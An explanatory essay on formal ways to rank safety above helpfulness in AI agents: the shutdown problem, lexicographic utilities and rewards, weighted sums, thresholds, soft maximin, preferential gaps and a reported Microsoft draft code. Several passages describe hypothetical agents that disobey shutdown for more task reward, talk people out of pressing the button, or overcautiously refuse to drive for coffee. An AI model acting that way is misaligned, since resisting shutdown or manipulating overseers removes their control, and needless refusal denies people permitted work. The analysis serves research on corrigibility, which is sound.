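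The designer still has to choose γ. Suppose each task is worth up to 1 point and γ is 10. An agent with three tasks left gets 10 points for shutting down and at most 3 for carrying on, so it obeys. With twelve tasks left, it can get 12 points by disobeying, which is more than the 10 for shutting down. A larger γ only raises the number of tasks at which this happens, and there may always be more tasks. An infinite γ would guarantee obedience, but then good and bad work would both have infinite utility, and the agent would have no reason to do its tasks well.

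### Two layers instead of one number

Benavoli and colleagues propose solving this with a *lexicographic order*, in which the agent compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. Each option gets a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the agent follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. With twelve tasks left, shutting down gives (1, 0) and disobeying gives (0, 12), so the agent shuts down. It would do the same with a million tasks left. When the instruction is to carry on, all the obedient options tie at 1, so the agent picks the one with the highest total task value.

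This determines how the agent responds to an instruction, but not whether it leaves people free to give one. The agent can reach (1, 12) if told to carry on, but gets (1, 0) if told to shut down. If it can influence the instruction and uses the same utilities to compare these cases, it gains by talking people out of pressing the button. Benavoli and colleagues cite a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer the button pressed or prefer it unpressed, and will act on that preference. They also note that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later, but their model does not include time.

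### Why one number cannot represent the order

Suppose safety s and helpfulness h can each be any real number, and safety comes first. Then (s, h) ranks above (s′, h′) exactly when s > s′, or when s = s′ and h > h′. To prove that no utility function represents this order, suppose some function u does.

For every safety score s, the candidate (s, 1) ranks above (s, 0), so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0). The gap between these two utilities contains at least one fraction, because there are fractions between any two real numbers. For any higher safety score s′, the candidate (s′, 0) ranks above (s, 1), so the gap for s′ lies entirely above the gap for s. Each safety score therefore gets a fraction of its own. But one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that one can't do this with the real numbers. There aren't enough fractions to give every safety score its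 own, so u can't exist.

The proof requires a continuous range of safety scores but only two levels of helpfulness. In the shutdown example, the top layer, obedience, has only two levels, so a single number can rank the outcomes. If t is the total value of the tasks, which can't be negative, the designer can use t/(1 + t), which is always below 1, and add 1 if the agent obeys.

This number no longer puts obedience first once there is uncertainty. A plan that is certain to obey and has t = 1 gets 1.5. A plan that obeys with probability 0.9 and always has t = 99 gets 0.9 + 0.99 = 1.89, so the agent accepts a 10% chance of disobeying in order to do more work. Squeezing t differently would change these values, but as long as more work has a higher utility, the agent would still accept some small enough risk of disobedience to do more of it.

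### A large enough weight for finitely many candidates

A designer who ranks a finite list of candidates by fixed scores can always use a weighted sum instead. Let each point of safety count as W points of helpfulness. The sum reproduces the lexicographic order whenever

W > (largest difference in helpfulness) / (smallest non-zero gap in safety),

because even the smallest lead on safety then outweighs the largest deficit on helpfulness.

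With safety first, the three imaginary assistants rank C, B, A. Their helpfulness scores differ by at most 55 points and their closest safety scores by 22, so any W above 2.5 works. (The formula is cautious. Checking each pair shows that anything above 28/22, or about 1.27, is enough.)

The required weight grows as the smallest gap shrinks. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of test questions that an assistant handles safely, and a fourth assistant is as helpful as A, at 90, but handles one question fewer than B. B must still rank above it, despite being 28 points less helpful:

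| Questions in the safety test | Gap in safety | Required W | Safety weight, if weights add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | above 28 | above 0.966 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | above 280 | above 0.9964 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | above 2,800 | above 0.99964 |

A more precise test therefore needs a larger weight, and a new candidate can make the old weight too small. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is large enough.

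### Lexicographic decision processes

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences lead to lexicographic rewards. They keep three of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) and drop continuity, which fails for someone who would not accept any risk of death for a dollar. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

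To get rewards for single steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the requirement that past events do not affect the order of possible futures. With two layers, the utility of a step followed by the rest of the run is then

u₁ = r₁ + a × u₁(rest)

u₂ = r₂ + b × u₁(rest) + c × u₂(rest),

where r₁ and r₂ are the step's rewards and a, b and c are multipliers that may differ from step to step. Both a and c must be positive, unless the step ends the run, in which case all three are zero. The lower layer never enters the formula for the top one, so no amount of it can compensate for a loss at the top. If two futures tie on u₁, the b terms are equal and u₂ decides.

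Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many layers there are. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain exactly two from an axiom they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every completely safe plan. They assume continuity only among the safe outcomes. The agent then compares plans by their probability of staying safe, and compares expected utility only if these probabilities are equal. It prefers a plan worth 5 with a 99.9% chance of safety to one worth 500 with a 99% chance.

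With these rewards, as with ordinary ones, some policy without any randomness is best from every starting point if the problem is finite and a and c are always below 1. Under a limit on average risk, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent is likely to start. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a limit on an average violates independence, which a lexicographic order satisfies.

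They also compare the methods on an agent that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. The best route can still be a shortcut through the region under a penalty for time spent there or a limit that allows some risk. Under the lexicographic order or a limit of zero, the best route is the shortest one that avoids the region.

### When the lower objective almost never counts

Safety scores are rarely equal, so a lexicographic order that puts safety first may never use the other objectives. Suppose two assistants are equally safe, each handling 62% of all questions safely, and a designer tests each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions. They have about a 1.8% probability of getting the same score. In the other 98% of cases, chance determines which assistant ranks first, even if one is far more helpful. Larger samples make this problem worse, because the probability of a tie falls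 to about 0.6% with 10,000 questions each.

The same happens with probabilities of harm. Benavoli and colleagues imagine telling a robot to take the car and fetch a coffee. Every drive has some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above all its tasks may refuse to go.

They reply that shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline prepares for the autopilot switching off by keeping a pilot on board. This is persuasive about what the instruction means, but their agent chooses the shutdown setting directly, with no uncertainty about whether the shutdown will work. A real agent's plans would differ slightly in how likely shutdown was to succeed, and an agent that put that probability before every other objective might spend all its time checking the switch.

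Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment.

### Thresholds and tolerances

One remedy is to count safety only up to a threshold, much as the threshold rule does. With a threshold of 60, the fourth assistant ranks first because it is the most helpful of the three that score at least 60 on safety. The designer has to justify choosing 60, and an assistant near the threshold may still pass or fail by luck.

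Another remedy is a tolerance, which treats small differences in safety as ties, but comparing assistants in pairs this way can produce a cycle. Suppose three assistants have helpfulness and safety scores of (60, 64), (70, 62) and (80, 60), and the tolerance is 3 points. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair ties on safety and the more helpful assistant wins. But the first beats the third, because it leads by 4 points on safety.

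The designer can avoid the cycle by keeping only the assistants within 3 points of the best safety score and choosing the most helpful of these. This rule selects (70, 62). But without the safest assistant, the best safety score is 62, and the rule selects (80, 60). The order of two assistants then depends on whether a third is present, as it did under mean win rate.

### Steep but finite penalties

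*Soft maximin* functions penalise bad scores very heavily without making any objective absolute. One version transforms each score x into ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise, and adds up the results. Offsetting a score of −1 on one objective takes a score of about 4.6 on another, offsetting −2 takes about 594, and offsetting −3 takes about 194 million. Avoiding large losses therefore has nearly absolute priority, while small losses can still be traded off against ordinary gains. No objective has priority in advance, because the total is most sensitive to whichever score is lowest.

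In the early 2020s, researchers compared the soft-maximin function with a thresholded lexicographic order. They trained each agent for 5,000 attempts on four tasks in small grid worlds, such as delivering bottles without leaving any on the floor. When dropped bottles could break, the lexicographic agent sometimes stalled at around attempt 2,000 and recovered only at around 4,000, because it ignored the delivery until side effects were within the threshold. The soft-maximin agent learned both objectives together and did better during training. By the end, the two agents performed equally well on three tasks, and the lexicographic agent did better on the fourth, which involved pushing a box.

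The researchers also multiplied the rewards for avoiding side effects by factors from 0.01 to 100. Soft maximin did better than the lexicographic agent in 5 of the 16 rescaled cases and worse in 2. Such small tests are weak evidence about today's agents, but the dependence on scale follows from the formula. A loss recorded as −1 can be offset by a gain of 4.6, but the same loss recorded as −3 requires a gain of 194 million, so a designer has to choose the units as carefully as the weights.

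### Leaving preferences incomplete

A designer could also give the agent no preference about when it shuts down, as Thornley has proposed. Suppose an agent writes reports and people may stop it after one hour or after two. It prefers four reports to three if it runs for one hour, and eight to seven if it runs for two. But it has no preference between four reports in one hour and eight in two. This is a preferential gap, not indifference, so adding a ninth report to the longer run doesn't create a preference.

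Such an agent can still have a reason not to interfere with the button. Suppose blocking it would take the time needed for one report, leaving the agent with one report fewer for either length of run. If the agent rejects any plan that gives a worse result at every length, it leaves the button alone and has no reason to talk people out of pressing it. However, this rule doesn't forbid interference that doesn't reduce the agent's output. Unlike the lexicographic order, which forbids disobedience outright, the preferential gap only removes the motive for it. Benavoli and colleagues note that designers can combine the two approaches.

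They also want agents to allow for gaps in people's preferences. Suppose option X leads option Y by 3 points on one objective and trails by 2 on another. A person with no settled exchange rate between the objectives weighs them slightly differently at each choice. The first objective's weight averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second gets the remainder. This person picks X about 84% of the time. An agent that assumes complete preferences will treat the other 16% of choices as mistakes.

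In this model, an agent that is certain what a person wants, and also thinks the person makes mistakes, never does best by letting the person decide. If people can answer "incomparable", a rational person no longer looks careless to the agent, and no other option dominates letting that person decide. But if the person is error-prone and the agent is overconfident, letting the person decide is still always dominated.

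### Microsoft's draft code

Companies also write priority orders in words. In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for its own models. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 and to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence.

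Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* that Microsoft's code for its AI models takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task. The code sets absolute limits, such as bans on cyberattacks and on producing deepfakes. It also prohibits models from using deception, collusion or other means to stop authorised people from reliably directing, changing or switching them off. Keeping people in control therefore comes before finishing a task. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

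If we read the code as a lexicographic order, its top layer consists mostly of prohibitions. This largely avoids the objection about ties, because many answers break no rule, and the model can choose among them by how well they serve the user. A model can also usually obey every prohibition by declining a task. Declining wouldn't satisfy goals such as preventing as many deaths as possible, which may conflict and always leave room for improvement.

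Some of the rules are still matters of degree. People's ability to switch a model off can be more or less reliable, and if any increase in reliability came before all useful work, the model would face the same problem as the robot sent for coffee. The word "reliably" therefore has to refer to a threshold that someone chooses. The ban on cyberattacks raises a similar question. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*, the code tries to separate defensive research from operational attack capability. But a model that can find a flaw in order to fix it may already have most of the ability needed to exploit it.
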